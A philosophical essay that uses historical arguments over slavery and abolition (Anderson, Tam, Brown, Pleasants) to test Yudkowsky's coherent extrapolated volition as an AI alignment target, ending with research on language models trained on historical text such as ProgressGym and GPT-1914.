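Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, finds that the methods moral philosophers rely on did little to settle the American debate over slavery. One was the Golden Rule, that we should treat others as we would want them to treat us. Abolitionists thought it plainly condemned slavery. Richard Furman, a Baptist minister in South Carolina, answered in 1822 that a father who would like his son to obey him is not therefore bound to obey his son. On Furman's reading, a master should treat his slaves as he would want a master to treat him, but he may keep them as slaves.

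Imagined role reversal had a similar problem. If owner A imagines himself in the place of the person he enslaves, he keeps his belief that freedom would do harm and concludes that he too would be better off enslaved.

Reflective equilibrium did not clearly favour the abolitionists either, because white people on both sides shared so many premises. Most of them accepted the authority of the Bible, thought that some people rightly ruled others, as husbands ruled wives, and believed that Black people were inferior. An abolitionist who held these beliefs had to reconcile opposition to slavery with the Bible, where Leviticus lets the Israelites buy slaves from other nations and Paul tells slaves to obey their masters. A slaveholder could fit his beliefs together more easily.

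Even people who reached the right principle could compromise on it. The Marquis de Condorcet, to whom Jefferson sent Banneker's almanac, held that slavery violated human rights, but he wanted to end it over several decades. He imagined that people freed at once would form mobs and take revenge, and that civilisation in the colonies would collapse. He also imagined that their former masters could teach them to use freedom responsibly, despite the rapes and murders those masters had committed.

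In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson*, Anderson adds that Condorcet wanted equal rights for women immediately, and she takes the contrast as a sign of bias. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody expected women with the vote to take violent revenge. An unbiased man who believed that freed people would do so might also have treated the two cases differently. Condorcet's choice of teachers is harder to defend. Fears like his lasted a long time among opponents of slavery. Bell-Romero (2025), in *Those who wish to see the Slave System decline*, finds that Cambridge abolitionists in the early nineteenth century still disagreed about what would become of freed people.

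### Resistance as evidence

Anderson traces these failures to power. Someone who can enforce his demands without answering to anyone finds it very hard to tell what he wants from what is right. If such people discuss slavery only among themselves, more discussion won't remove the bias, because they all share it. She therefore thinks the people they rule have to force their way into the discussion. In a passage Tam quotes, she writes that the powerful "won't really listen to reason" as long as they can routinely enforce their desires.

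Enslaved people constantly resisted slavery. They ran away, broke tools, left plantations without a pass, and killed and ate their owners' pigs. Anderson treats each of these acts as a declaration that the person did not accept slavery.

Slaves' escapes were also evidence against Calhoun and Fitzhugh's claim that slavery was better for labourers than poverty in freedom. If they were right, some poor free workers should have gone south to look for masters. Anderson points out that slaves kept escaping to the North, while no comparable migration of free workers went south. R. M. Hare described such a migration, but only to his fictional island of Juba. A few free Black Southerners did petition for enslavement in the 1850s, but mostly because their states threatened to expel them and they wanted to stay with their families.

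Abraham Lincoln answered the same claim by citing his own experience. In a note that Teaching American History prints as *Fragment on Free Labor*, he wrote that he had been a hired labourer twenty-five years earlier. He added that the hired man of yesterday works for himself today and will hire others tomorrow.

A determined owner could explain away even runaways. In 1851 the Louisiana physician Samuel Cartwright claimed that slaves ran away because of a mental illness he called drapetomania. But resistance cost owners money and forced officials to respond. Drawing on Anderson's work, Tam reports that authorities in the French Caribbean and the American South gave slaves some rights after unrest, including free Saturday afternoons and a way to complain about abuse.

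Black abolitionists also changed what the movement asked for. White abolitionists tended to condemn slavery as cruel and offer pity and protection, while Black abolitionists demanded full legal and political rights. Black soldiers gave white people a reason to doubt that slaves were unfit for freedom.

### Trials of free labour

Freeing people would also show what they do with their freedom. In *The Quest for Free Labor*, Anderson (2014) treats Haiti, Jamaica and the United States after abolition as "experiments in living", in which people try new rules and find out whether they can accept the results.

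The most direct test of Jefferson's fear of a race war took place in Antigua, a British sugar island. Antigua freed all its slaves at once on 1 August 1834, without the years of compulsory "apprenticeship" that most other British colonies imposed. Two American abolitionists, James Thome and Horace Kimball, visited and reported that the change had been peaceful. The test was imperfect because planters owned nearly all the land, so most freed people had to go on working for them. It also did not persuade everyone, and in 1845 Hammond wrote to Clarkson that slavery was right.

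Elsewhere people disagreed about what the trials had shown. When plantation output fell and freed people refused to work long hours, white observers concluded that they were lazy and unready for freedom. Anderson's interpretation is that freed people were growing their own food, recovering from injuries and spending time with their families. They wanted to be their own bosses, which white republicans admired in everyone else. More data about sugar production would not have corrected an observer who judged freedom by plantation output, because it would not have shown him what freed people were trying to achieve.

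She argues that in all three countries, freed people won more freedom by contesting the terms of their work than the moral arguments of many white abolitionists would have given them. Most of these trials came after Parliament voted for emancipation in 1833, so they can't explain that vote, but they could still have affected whether people later believed emancipation had been right.

Anderson (2023), in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, uses this history to judge whether a change of opinion is an improvement. She proposes that we look at how the change came about, and trust it more if it came from reducing bias or from practical trials. If we judged it by whether people now agree with us, we would be assuming what we set out to prove. She compares her approach to a drug trial in which neither doctors nor patients know who has received the real drug. The method doesn't guarantee a true result,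 but it gives us more reason to believe the result than wishful thinking would.

### Knowing and not acting

Tam accepts much of this but thinks Anderson misdescribes Britain. Enslaved people in the colonies could not take an equal part in a movement that white Britons ran from London. Former slaves such as Ottobah Cugoano and Olaudah Equiano campaigned there and refuted claims about Black incapacity, but they were a small minority. Tam also thinks most Britons had no moral mistake to correct, because they already knew slavery was evil. Even the slave trade's defenders in Parliament mostly avoided questions of justice and talked about the economy.

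In her view, loyalty held people back. Members of a group feel they owe it to each other to follow the group's norms, and this can outweigh what they privately believe is right. She borrows an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. Under segregation in the American South, some restaurants and hotels turned Black customers away even though serving them would have been more profitable. Some of these businesses wanted to stop but did not want to be the first, and they later lobbied for the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbade the practice.

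Tam says that British abolitionists succeeded by speaking to fellow Britons about national honour. Granville Sharp, one of their leaders, called slavery a "national sin". In 1772 he had helped bring the case of James Somerset, an enslaved man in London, before Lord Mansfield, the chief justice. Mansfield freed Somerset, and campaigners could then say that slavery was a colonial corruption of English liberty. Burton, in *Debates over Slavery and Abolition*, notes that much of the public wrongly concluded that Mansfield had abolished slavery in Britain. This factual error seems to have helped the abolitionists.

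One piece of Tam's evidence counts against her claim that the public already knew slavery was wrong. She quotes the writer Robert Bisset, who recalled in 1805 that in earlier times even the most ardent friends of English freedom had not questioned whether slavery was just. If he was right, those people were mistaken about slavery rather than suppressing a judgement that it was wrong.

The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, gives her better support. He finds many people who learned about the Atlantic slave trade, were horrified, and did nothing. He compares them to people today who know that raising animals for meat is cruel but eat meat anyway because everyone does.

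The philosopher Nigel Pleasants (not the Virginia Quaker) has another explanation for why moral argument was not enough. He thinks people put up with slavery because practical obstacles kept them from imagining that the world could do without it. The evangelist George Whitefield, for example, had been outraged by the treatment of slaves in the American South. But in a 1751 letter quoted by Gospel Studies, he wrote that "hot countries cannot be cultivated without Negroes". When he died, he left more than fifty slaves, who worked the land of his Georgia orphanage. Ryrie (2022) likewise describes Protestants who were uneasy about the slave trade but thought it was a reality they had to work with.

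If Pleasants is right, factual error explains more than the surveys of living people might suggest. But the error was about which alternatives were possible, and such a belief is hard to correct by thought alone. Someone usually has to run a farm or a colony without slaves and show that it works. The explanation also fits some people less well than others. Patrick Henry, for example, knew Quakers who lived without slaves, and he admired them for it.

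### Quakers, petitioners and animals

Critics of Anderson object that she draws a general law from very few cases. Neta Crawford, a political scientist, argues in *Argument and Change in World Politics* that ethical argument helped to end slavery, and the Quakers' history seems to support her. Woolman and others spent years trying to persuade slaveholding members, and no slave revolt forced the Quakers to act. In 1758 their governing body in Philadelphia barred members who bought or sold slaves from its business, and in 1776 it told local meetings to expel those who refused to free the people they held.

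The Quakers were an unusual audience, though. According to Brown, they had no fixed theology and made more room for dissenters than other churches did. They were also uneasy about wealth and opposed to violence, and slavery involved a great deal of both. They used pressure as well as argument, since a member who would not listen could lose his place in the community.

British petitioners are another hard case for Anderson. Nearly 400,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, and most had never met a slave or faced a revolt. The Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters* suggests that abolition may be the most complete victory of any moral argument in history. Animal Charity Evaluators, which looks for lessons for animal advocates, found that Britons still widely regarded slavery as productive in 1807. Supporters of abolition expected it to hurt parts of the economy but thought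 it worth doing on moral grounds.

But a weaver in Manchester had little to lose by signing a petition. If ending slavery would benefit an enslaved person by 100 units and leave the weaver worse off by 1, he would support it as long as he gave that person's welfare a weight above 0.01. Owner B, whose weight is 0.2, would have signed too if he had owned nobody. The petitions show that argument can persuade people who have little to lose. Anderson could accept this, because her claim is about people with power over others.

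The objection that troubles her most concerns groups that cannot protest, such as animals and small children. Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822 and limited children's working hours in factories in 1833, so resistance by the victims cannot be necessary for every moral improvement.

Advocates who have to speak for others can get things wrong. Brown says that no abolitionist really asked enslaved people what they wanted for themselves, and that nearly all abolitionists expected freed people to go on working much as before. Former slaves corrected this mistake themselves, which cattle cannot do.

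### Was abolition an accident?

These accounts explain how opinion changed, but not whether it was bound to change. Brown thinks what happened was very unlikely. In his account, many people in Britain and America disliked slavery by the 1770s, but nobody powerful had much reason to attack it until the quarrel over American independence. British writers then mocked the colonists for demanding liberty while holding slaves, and colonists blamed British merchants for bringing the slaves. Without that split, he thinks, politicians in London would have avoided the subject, since Americans who had resisted a tax on tea would hardly have accepted rules about their slaves.

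He adds that Britain became the most powerful country in the world after 1815 and pressed other states to give up the slave trade. He thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century.

The philosopher William MacAskill relied heavily on Brown's research in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), where he argued that values are more fragile than we think and that abolition was not inevitable. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed both men on its podcast, reports that this was among the book's claims that reviewers disputed most often.

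*Why Was Slavery Abolished?* (2025) sets out a Marxist economic argument that slavery would have died out as economies industrialised, whatever Clarkson and Wilberforce did. On this view, industrial employers needed workers they could move from one trade to another, while slavery tied workers to one place and left their owners with fixed costs.

The historical evidence counts against this version. As The New York Review of Books notes, slavery in the Americas was very profitable, and the historian Seymour Drescher called Britain's abolition of its slave trade in 1807 an act of "econocide". English cotton mills made slavery in the American South more valuable by buying the cotton that slaves grew. A better version is that industry produced large towns full of people who read newspapers, owned no slaves and could organise petitions. They could turn against slavery even while others profited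 from it.

80,000 Hours draws on its interview with Brown to argue that abolition was contingent, because only one lasting movement against slavery has ever arisen. If abolition had been inevitable, we would expect several independent movements. This evidence is weak because the first successful movement influenced everyone who came later, so we can't tell whether other movements would have started without it.

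It is also possible that a strong antislavery movement would have started eventually, and that only its date was an accident. Suppose that, without the American Revolution, such a movement had a 10% chance of starting in each decade after 1780. The chance that none would have started by 1980 is 0.9^20, or about 12%. If the chance in each decade was only 2%, the result is about 67%. We have no way to choose between these figures, and Brown himself says that nobody can know what would have happened.

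His claim that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force seems too strong. Enslaved people in Saint-Domingue won their freedom by revolt, and France confirmed it in 1794. But Napoleon restored slavery in other French colonies in 1802.

### What a slaveholder would need besides facts and time

Each of these accounts suggests something that idealised reflection would have to include if it were to repeat what changed people's minds.

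| Account | Why people went on accepting slavery | What reflection would need |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson | owners had the power to ignore the people they wronged | testimony that owners can't dismiss, and trials that freed people help to judge |
| Tam | loyalty to the group outweighed private conscience | a group that the person belongs to and that would also change |
| Nigel Pleasants | people thought slavery indispensable | working examples of life without it |
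| Brown | people who disliked slavery had little reason to act | an occasion that links the cause to other things they want |
| Economic accounts | slavery paid | less to lose by ending it |

Testimony can do more than supply facts. The economist Adam Smith tried to judge conduct as a well-informed and impartial spectator would, much as Firth did later. Garrett argues in *Gew gaws, baubles, frivolous objects, and trinkets* that Cugoano, who had been enslaved, exposed an important gap in Smith's view through his account of what was wrong with slavery.

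Social pressure is harder to justify as part of reflection. Brandt kept praise and threats out of his procedure because they can make a person want something regardless of the facts. Pressure in Virginia mostly favoured slavery. Robert Carter's neighbours objected when he freed people, and Edward Coles moved to Illinois. A procedure that exposed a planter to the opinions of everyone around him might only have strengthened his support for slavery.

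Anderson could answer that real pressure was needed because owners had so much to lose, and that in an imagined process they would lose nothing by listening. This answer would work for owner F, whose false belief comes from having so much to lose, but not for owner B, who has no false belief to correct.

Trials raise a different problem. Anderson observes that people often deliberate carefully and then regret their decision once they have lived with the results. A person who knew everything would know the results in advance, but anyone trying to work out what that person would think has to predict them. Condorcet was trying to be fair, yet he predicted that freedom would lead to mobs, without hearing from freed people what they meant to do with it.

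## Coherent extrapolated volition and the founders

Condorcet had to guess what freed people would do, and guessed badly. A machine that understood people far better might predict what they would do and what they would come to want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should work out what humanity would want after idealised reflection, and act on the wishes that people would then share.

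Yudkowsky was arguing against programmers who hoped to build a few moral principles into a powerful AI. If they chose a bad principle, people might have to live with it for good. Under coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, the programmers would instead have the AI work out what people would want, and people might want to replace CEV with something else. Yudkowsky admitted that he might drop the idea within a year. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* keeps the idea but advises against trying it on the first such AI, because it would be so hard to get right.

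### Fred's diamond and Fred's grudge

Yudkowsky explains the proposal with stories about a man named Fred. In one, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A would not help him, because he wanted the box only for the diamond. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to take box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Owner A, who keeps people enslaved only because he thinks freedom would harm them, has made the same sort of mistake as Fred.

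In another story, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact, Fred hates Steve and made up the reason afterwards. Fred also thinks that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. This hope would grow stronger as he matured, and with less hatred, he would be horrified by what he had planned. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

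This works because Fred already wants to be rid of his hatred. If he were content to hate, we would have no reason, on his own terms, to reduce his hatred rather than his scruples. Patrick Henry resembles Fred because he lamented his failure to live up to the precepts of virtue. James Henry Hammond, who wrote that slaveholders were determined to continue as masters, showed no such regret.

CEV has four main clauses, and most of them address particular faults.

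| What people would want if they... | Yudkowsky's illustration | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| knew more | Fred learns which box holds the diamond | factual error |
| thought faster | someone with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana thinks for another week and finds a simple one | reasoning error |
| were more the people they wished they were | Fred loses his hatred of Steve | weakness of will, and bad values that the person regrets |
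| had grown up farther together | nobody should have to decide alone in a padded cell | none in particular |

None of these clauses deals directly with owner B, who has no wish to care more about the people he enslaves. Growing up farther with other people might change him, and Yudkowsky wanted the extrapolation to include the social influences that make people kinder. But planters also grew up together, among neighbours who mostly supported slavery. The extrapolation could leave out bad influences, but it would have to judge which ones were bad by what people themselves would want. Yudkowsky accepts this limit, comparing the process to climbing a mountain from the foothills of one's present self and saying that one's volition cannot reach down "like a skyhook" and lift one up.

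### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky used three rough measures of how far the AI could trust an extrapolation. One, spread, is how unpredictable the result is. In the earlier example of the two books, owner G frees the people he enslaves if he first reads the former slave's account, but keeps them enslaved if he first reads about the revolt. If both orders are equally likely, his volition has a large spread.

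Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse a banana if he were offered one and complain if he weren't. Henry's volition was muddled if he really wanted both to live without slaves and to avoid the inconvenience of doing so.

Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. If the distance is short, he would readily agree. If it is medium, he would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious. If it is long, he could not understand the result. Franklin's abolitionism was probably at a medium distance from the young printer who ran advertisements for slaves.

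As these measures grew, the AI was to become more cautious, especially about making things happen. Suppose there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thought this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop them from destroying it. By the time he published the paper, he doubted whether such rules belonged in the first version of CEV.

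It is hard to say whether this caution would have favoured or opposed emancipation in Virginia. A warning from the future against owning people would have counted heavily, but Jefferson, who feared a race war, would have called general emancipation the dangerous step. If the AI found human wishes too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky wanted it to consult a programmer or shut down. That is sensible for a machine that might otherwise ruin the world, but it would have left slavery in Virginia in place.

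### The argument from history

Yudkowsky thought that people's moral ideas had improved greatly over the last few thousand years, and he wanted CEV to look ahead to further improvements. One of our common practices may be a crime that we regard as a "normal and harmless institution", as people once regarded slavery. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school. If an AI could extrapolate our moral growth far enough, we would learn of the crime now rather than centuries later.

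He does not set this out as a formal argument, but the hope that it would work for us as it would have worked for slaveholders depends on three premises:

1. People supported slavery because of errors that extrapolation would remove.
2. The values they would have been left with condemn slavery.
3. Our own moral errors are of the same kind.
4. Extrapolation would therefore correct our errors too.

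One defence of the first premise is that if slaveholders would still have been racists after extrapolation, then either the facts justify racism or slaveholders thought by rules utterly unlike ours, giving no weight to consistency or empathy. Since neither is credible, the argument goes, extrapolation would have ended their racism. But owner B is a third possibility. He is consistent and feels some empathy for the people he enslaves, so he gives their welfare a weight of 0.2 rather than zero, but he cares much more about his own welfare.

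We can't tell how many people gave up open support for slavery by thinking about it, because the South first lost a war over slavery and later generations grew up with no slaves to lose. The quick disappearance of that support is therefore not good evidence against B's importance.

*Value evolution*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people adopt moral improvements when these benefit whoever is in power, and that reflection has little to do with it. On this account, northern farmers opposed slavery because their short growing season made hired workers cheaper than slaves, and new farm machinery was about to make slavery unprofitable in the South too. Commenters replied that machines did not pick most cotton until the mid-twentieth century, that northern factories could have used slaves all year, and that most tropical colonies in the Americas abolished slavery before the United States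 did.

More importantly, another commenter argued that CEV concerns how people would adjust their current values if they had the time and ability to think them through, not what they will come to value. If so, economic causes of abolition are no objection to CEV, but abolition is no longer good evidence for it either. If social change is a different process from reflection, society's turn against slavery does not show that reflection would have turned slaveholders against it.

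### Ancient Romans

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, the AI researcher Nate Soares asks readers to imagine that the Romans had permanently fixed their morals two thousand years ago. He thinks it would be just as tragic for any modern society to do so, and that whoever builds a very powerful AI should hand the future to a process that lets morality keep improving. If they do this well, he says, it shouldn't matter who they are, because the process should reach the same result from different starting points. He guesses that extrapolating his own values would give nearly the same result as extrapolating everyone's.

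A commenter called this false because he thought people's values could settle in many different places after reflection, with no neutral way to choose among them. He compared moral intuitions to train lines that share a track and then divide, where we can't work out from the shared track which line is the right continuation.

A defender of the post replied that people may never agree about chocolate and vanilla ice cream, but he expected a great deal of agreement on whether enslaving people is good or bad. He gave several reasons, including that human brains are very similar and that moral opinion has already converged a good deal.

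The similarity of human brains is weak evidence that people's values would converge on reflection, since Calhoun and Woolman had the same kind of brain and disagreed about slavery. The convergence so far is again historical evidence, and some of it has nothing to do with reflection. If one country conquers another, the descendants of the conquered may share the conquerors' values a century later, but this does not show what their ancestors would have concluded by thinking.

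The prediction is much safer for people alive now, because nearly all of them already condemn slavery. The Romans are a harder test than the Virginians. Jefferson pointed out that Roman slaves included Epictetus and Terence, so educated Romans could hardly have believed that slaves were incapable of thought, the error people most often blame for American slavery. They owned people anyway, though they may have had other false beliefs, perhaps that no great city could feed itself without slaves.

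### If the fault was in the values

The third premise, that our errors resemble theirs, may be true in an unwelcome way. One of Yudkowsky's examples is keeping chimpanzees in cages. Zoo visitors can see the cages, and many people who know that animals suffer in our care do nothing about it. If that is a moral crime, some of us are more like owner B or owner C than owner A.

That suggests an argument for the opposite conclusion. Some slaveholders would still have accepted slavery with true beliefs and sound reasoning, because of what they valued for its own sake. Extrapolating their values would have preserved this fault. Our values may contain similar faults, which extrapolation would also preserve.

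Extrapolation could even make matters worse, because a false belief can lead someone with bad values to act well. Imagine an owner who gives other people's welfare a weight of 0.2 relative to his own. He knows that freedom is worth 100 to a person he enslaves, and wrongly thinks that freeing that person would lower his own welfare by only 15. His total is 0.2 × 100 − 15 = +5, so he frees the person. If he had known that his loss would be 30, his total would have been −10, and he would have kept the person enslaved.

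To correct such an owner, we would have to change what he cares about. Carlsmith discusses this difficulty in an essay on C. S. Lewis, who feared that one generation would gain the power to decide what all later generations valued. Lewis compared people who shape others' values without believing in objective morality to poultry-keepers raising birds for purposes the birds know nothing about.

Carlsmith thinks that Lewis's idea of tyranny is too broad, but that Lewis found a real problem for anti-realists. They can help someone see what follows from his own values, but if his deepest values differ from theirs, making him share theirs looks more like conditioning than argument. Carlsmith also thinks that CEV doesn't avoid influencing the future, because it lets the preferences of people alive now shape it.

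He adds that some people have no settled values to respect. A small child's values are partly unformed, and whoever raises him has to help form them. The planter's child whom Jefferson described was learning his father's rage. Extrapolating from that child at five might give a very different result from extrapolating from him at forty, and it isn't obvious that either would reveal what he really valued.

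Both arguments about slaveholders claim too much, because we don't know whether extrapolation would have corrected most of them or hardly any. A more modest case for CEV doesn't depend on the answer. Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a very powerful AI and are afraid of getting it wrong. They would ignore advice to give up their religion. He thinks the best advice they might accept is not to trust their present selves, and to extrapolate the volition of everyone in the world instead. He concludes that he should take this advice too.

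If Calhoun had written his values into the machine, slavery would have been permanent. If he had instead told it to extrapolate from everyone, including the people he enslaved, those people would have had at least a chance of freedom. That is a good reason to prefer CEV to locking in anyone's present values, but it doesn't guarantee that CEV would get the right answer.

### Whose wishes count

The chance depends heavily on the starting set, the people whose values go into the extrapolation. A hypothetical society has 100 people, 40 of them enslaved, which is close to Virginia's share in 1790. Twenty owners hold two people each, and the other 40 are free and own nobody. Everyone has finished reflecting and knows the facts.

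Freedom is worth 100 to each enslaved person. Each owner is like owner B, with a total of −10 for every person he would free, or −20 altogether. The other free people mildly dislike the change, at −5 each.

| Starting set | People for and against emancipation | Combined strength for | Combined strength against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners only | 0 and 20 | 0 | 400 |
| All free people | 0 and 60 | 0 | 600 |
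| Everyone | 40 and 60 | 4,000 | 600 |

Each person's values are the same in every row. If the AI added up the strength of people's wishes, it would end slavery only when the starting set included the enslaved. If it took a majority vote, slavery would survive in every row.

Yudkowsky rejected simple majority voting. He gave no formula for coherence, but he said that a strong and clear preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one among 60%. Counting the strength of preferences would help the enslaved as long as the owners did not care too much about keeping slavery. If each owner loved being a master so much that emancipation was worth −200 to him, the total strength of preference against emancipation would rise to 4,200, which would be enough to preserve slavery.

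He also hoped that kindness would add up while hatred cancelled out. Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes agree, whereas two peoples who hate each other have opposing wishes. Slavery is a bad case for this hope because slaveholders shared a contempt for the same people, and nothing would cancel it if those people had no part in the extrapolation.

Arbital proposes extrapolating from everyone now alive. This includes young children and people who have never heard of AI, because ignoring them would be unfair and they will have to live in the resulting future. The rule would have included enslaved people if applied in 1790. The rule leaves out the dead and nonhuman animals, partly because our extrapolated selves will act for them if we ought to care about them.

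A planter could have said the same about the people he enslaved. In the table, the free people have already finished reflecting, and they still would not act for the enslaved. Arbital has other reasons for leaving animals out; for example, their extrapolated wishes might be very strange. But other people's reflection will protect those left out only if the people reflecting have the right values.

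A commenter on the entry doubts that "everyone now alive" is as natural a choice as Arbital suggests. A rich woman might want to weight people by their present influence, and a traditionalist might want to include everyone who has ever lived. He adds that if the purpose is to stop people fighting over the AI, equal shares may fail because they would take a great deal of influence away from the people building it, an objection the planters would have made in 1790.

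### A majority that wants slaves

Arbital's discussion also raises the possibility that slavery could return. Suppose that 90% of people, after extrapolation, would be happy for artificial minds to be owned as slaves, so long as they themselves were among the owners. The artificial minds have no say, because nobody has built them yet.

Arbital suggests a series of checks. The AI would first extrapolate everyone's wishes. It would then extrapolate only the project's contributors, who could accept or reject the first result but not edit it. If they rejected it, the AI would start again, leaving out any part of a person's decision-making that would disregard other people if given unchecked power. If the contributors rejected the new result too, the AI would shut down.

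Letting the builders reject the result of the extrapolation might protect artificial minds from a selfish majority if the builders were better than everyone else. It would have done little for the enslaved if the builders had been planters, because planters would have had no reason to reject a result that kept slavery.

The second attempt looks more promising, since owners had nearly unchecked power over the people they held, and we know how they used it. But owner B still gives those people a weight of 0.2, and someone would have to decide whether that is low enough to exclude him. That decision is a moral judgement about B that his own reflection didn't supply.

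The rules for combining wishes matter too. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a warning to the entry, crediting Thomas Cederborg, about a form of bargaining in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if talks fail. Suppose that 1% of people truly want everyone else to suffer, and that the suffering would be 100 times as bad as the best outcome would be good. For everyone else, failed talks would then have an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would be better off giving the cruel 1% almost anything to avoid that risk.

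### Who marks the answer

Suppose someone ran CEV and checked the result before letting the AI act on it. Arbital gives the example of ancient Greeks who do this and are horrified to find a future without glorious deaths in battle. They might reject the result because its values are better than their own.

Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. To illustrate the difficulty with this, he imagined America in 1800 seeing America in 2000. He thought even most abolitionists would have recoiled from marriage between Black and white people, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a mistake if it led there. A Last Judge from 1800 might therefore have rejected a future that we think is far better than his own time.

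Like the founders, we would judge an extrapolation of our values by the values we already hold. If it supported bringing back slavery, we would conclude that the method was broken. If it supported closing the zoos, some of us would be impressed and others would suspect an error. We treat the condemnation of slavery as a sign that reflection works because we already condemn slavery, so we can't use it to judge how well the method works on questions where we are wrong.

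*Value evolution* goes further and claims that there can be no evidence of moral progress. It challenges readers to describe a history that would lead a whole society to think its ancestors had better values, yet keep its own for another hundred years. One commenter answered that most societies have believed that morals were decaying. Another replied that those societies usually thought people had become worse at living up to the old standards, not that the standards themselves had become worse.

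The challenge shows that our approval of our own values proves very little, but it does not rule out Anderson's approach of judging a change of opinion by how it came about.

Arbital offers a similar defence of CEV. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree on how to measure it, more easily if they haven't yet seen the result, and people who disagree about morality might likewise agree on a method of extrapolation. But the physicists' answers can be checked against the electron's actual mass. If moral realism is false, there is no fact independent of people's attitudes to check moral answers against, and choosing the extrapolation method may already settle the dispute.

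### Models of past centuries

Some researchers have tried to measure moral progress with language models. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worry that today's models will reinforce their users' moral errors. They want AI systems to learn how values have changed, and they give the abolition of slavery as an example of progress.

The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022. For each of nine centuries, they further trained two sizes of Llama 3, a modern language model, on that century's writing, producing 18 historical models. They then drew up 5,104 questions about moral dilemmas and general outlook, and turned each model's answers into a profile of 19 numbers.

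They use the profiles to set three tasks for other AI systems. The first is to keep up with people's values as they change from century to century, and the second is to predict how those values will change. In the third, the system and the simulated people influence each other, and the researchers measure whether the people end up further ahead or further behind than they did in real history. To show that the tasks are workable, the researchers provide simple methods of their own, including one that projects past changes forward.

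The scoring shows how hard it is to avoid judging the answer by our own values. In the second task, a system scores well if its profile resembles those of later centuries. The score adds up nine comparisons for each century's attempt. A profile that matches the twenty-first century can count in all nine, while one that matches the thirteenth can count in only one.

The scoring therefore treats later values as better. If people in the 1850s had become more favourable to slavery than their grandparents, a system that predicted this would have gained marks until opinion changed again. A system that found a real error in our own century's values would lose marks.

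The sources are also narrow. Judging by the number of documents from each source multiplied by their average length, more than two-thirds of the text is legal writing. Nearly all of the documents are in English. Enslaved people had little chance to write laws or publish books, so the simulated people of the eighteenth century mostly represent the views of those who did, which is a version of the starting-set problem.

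### Models that know too much

Another weakness of these models is that Llama 3 was trained on modern books and websites before it was trained on anything from the eighteenth century. If its eighteenth-century version produces text condemning slavery, it may be repeating what people wrote long afterwards.

Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, tested how serious this problem is. They gave GPT-4o, a modern model, passages from books published between 1905 and 1914 and told it to continue them in the same style. A program trained to date prose mostly placed its continuations in the twenty-first century. Giving the model twenty examples instead of one did not help.

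Further training worked better. A smaller modern model trained on about two thousand passages from those years fooled the dating program, but human readers were harder to fool. To test them, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the smaller model on about 200 passages from the period, each paired with a question that the passage answered. Experts then had to pick the real period passage from four answers to the same question. They chose it 56% of the time and the retrained model's answer 30% of the time. Random guessing would have given 25% for each.

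Experts also found it hard to judge a single answer by itself. They struggled, for example, to decide how ethnocentric a passage had to be to sound right for 1914. Judging whether a model has the racial attitudes of a Virginia planter in 1787 would be at least as hard.

Underwood and colleagues think the only sure way to keep later ideas out of a model is to train it from scratch on old text alone. They did this with GPT-1914, which they trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. It matched the period's style well and cost them the equivalent of about $1,440 in computing. But it was very small by modern standards, and its writing was much less coherent than GPT-4o's. It is also no substitute for the founders, because the people who wrote those books had lived through or after the end of slavery in the Americas.

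The training data of a model for the founders would have to stop at about 1787. It would still include the Quakers Woolman and Benezet. If the model's output condemned slavery, we could not tell whether the condemnation followed from principles that slaveholders held or was copied from the Quakers. We could leave the antislavery books out, but then the model would lack some of the arguments that reflection is supposed to consider.

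Underwood and colleagues suggest a better use for such models: training them with and without a particular group of writers and comparing the results. Someone could do this with Benezet's books to measure how much they change what a model writes about slavery, which might tell us something about his influence on what people said in print.

It would tell us much less about what a slaveholder would have done after reflection. A language model learns which words tend to follow which, and it gives up nothing by condemning slavery. Henry also condemned slavery, in a letter that such a model could learn to imitate closely, but he continued to enslave people at Red Hill.
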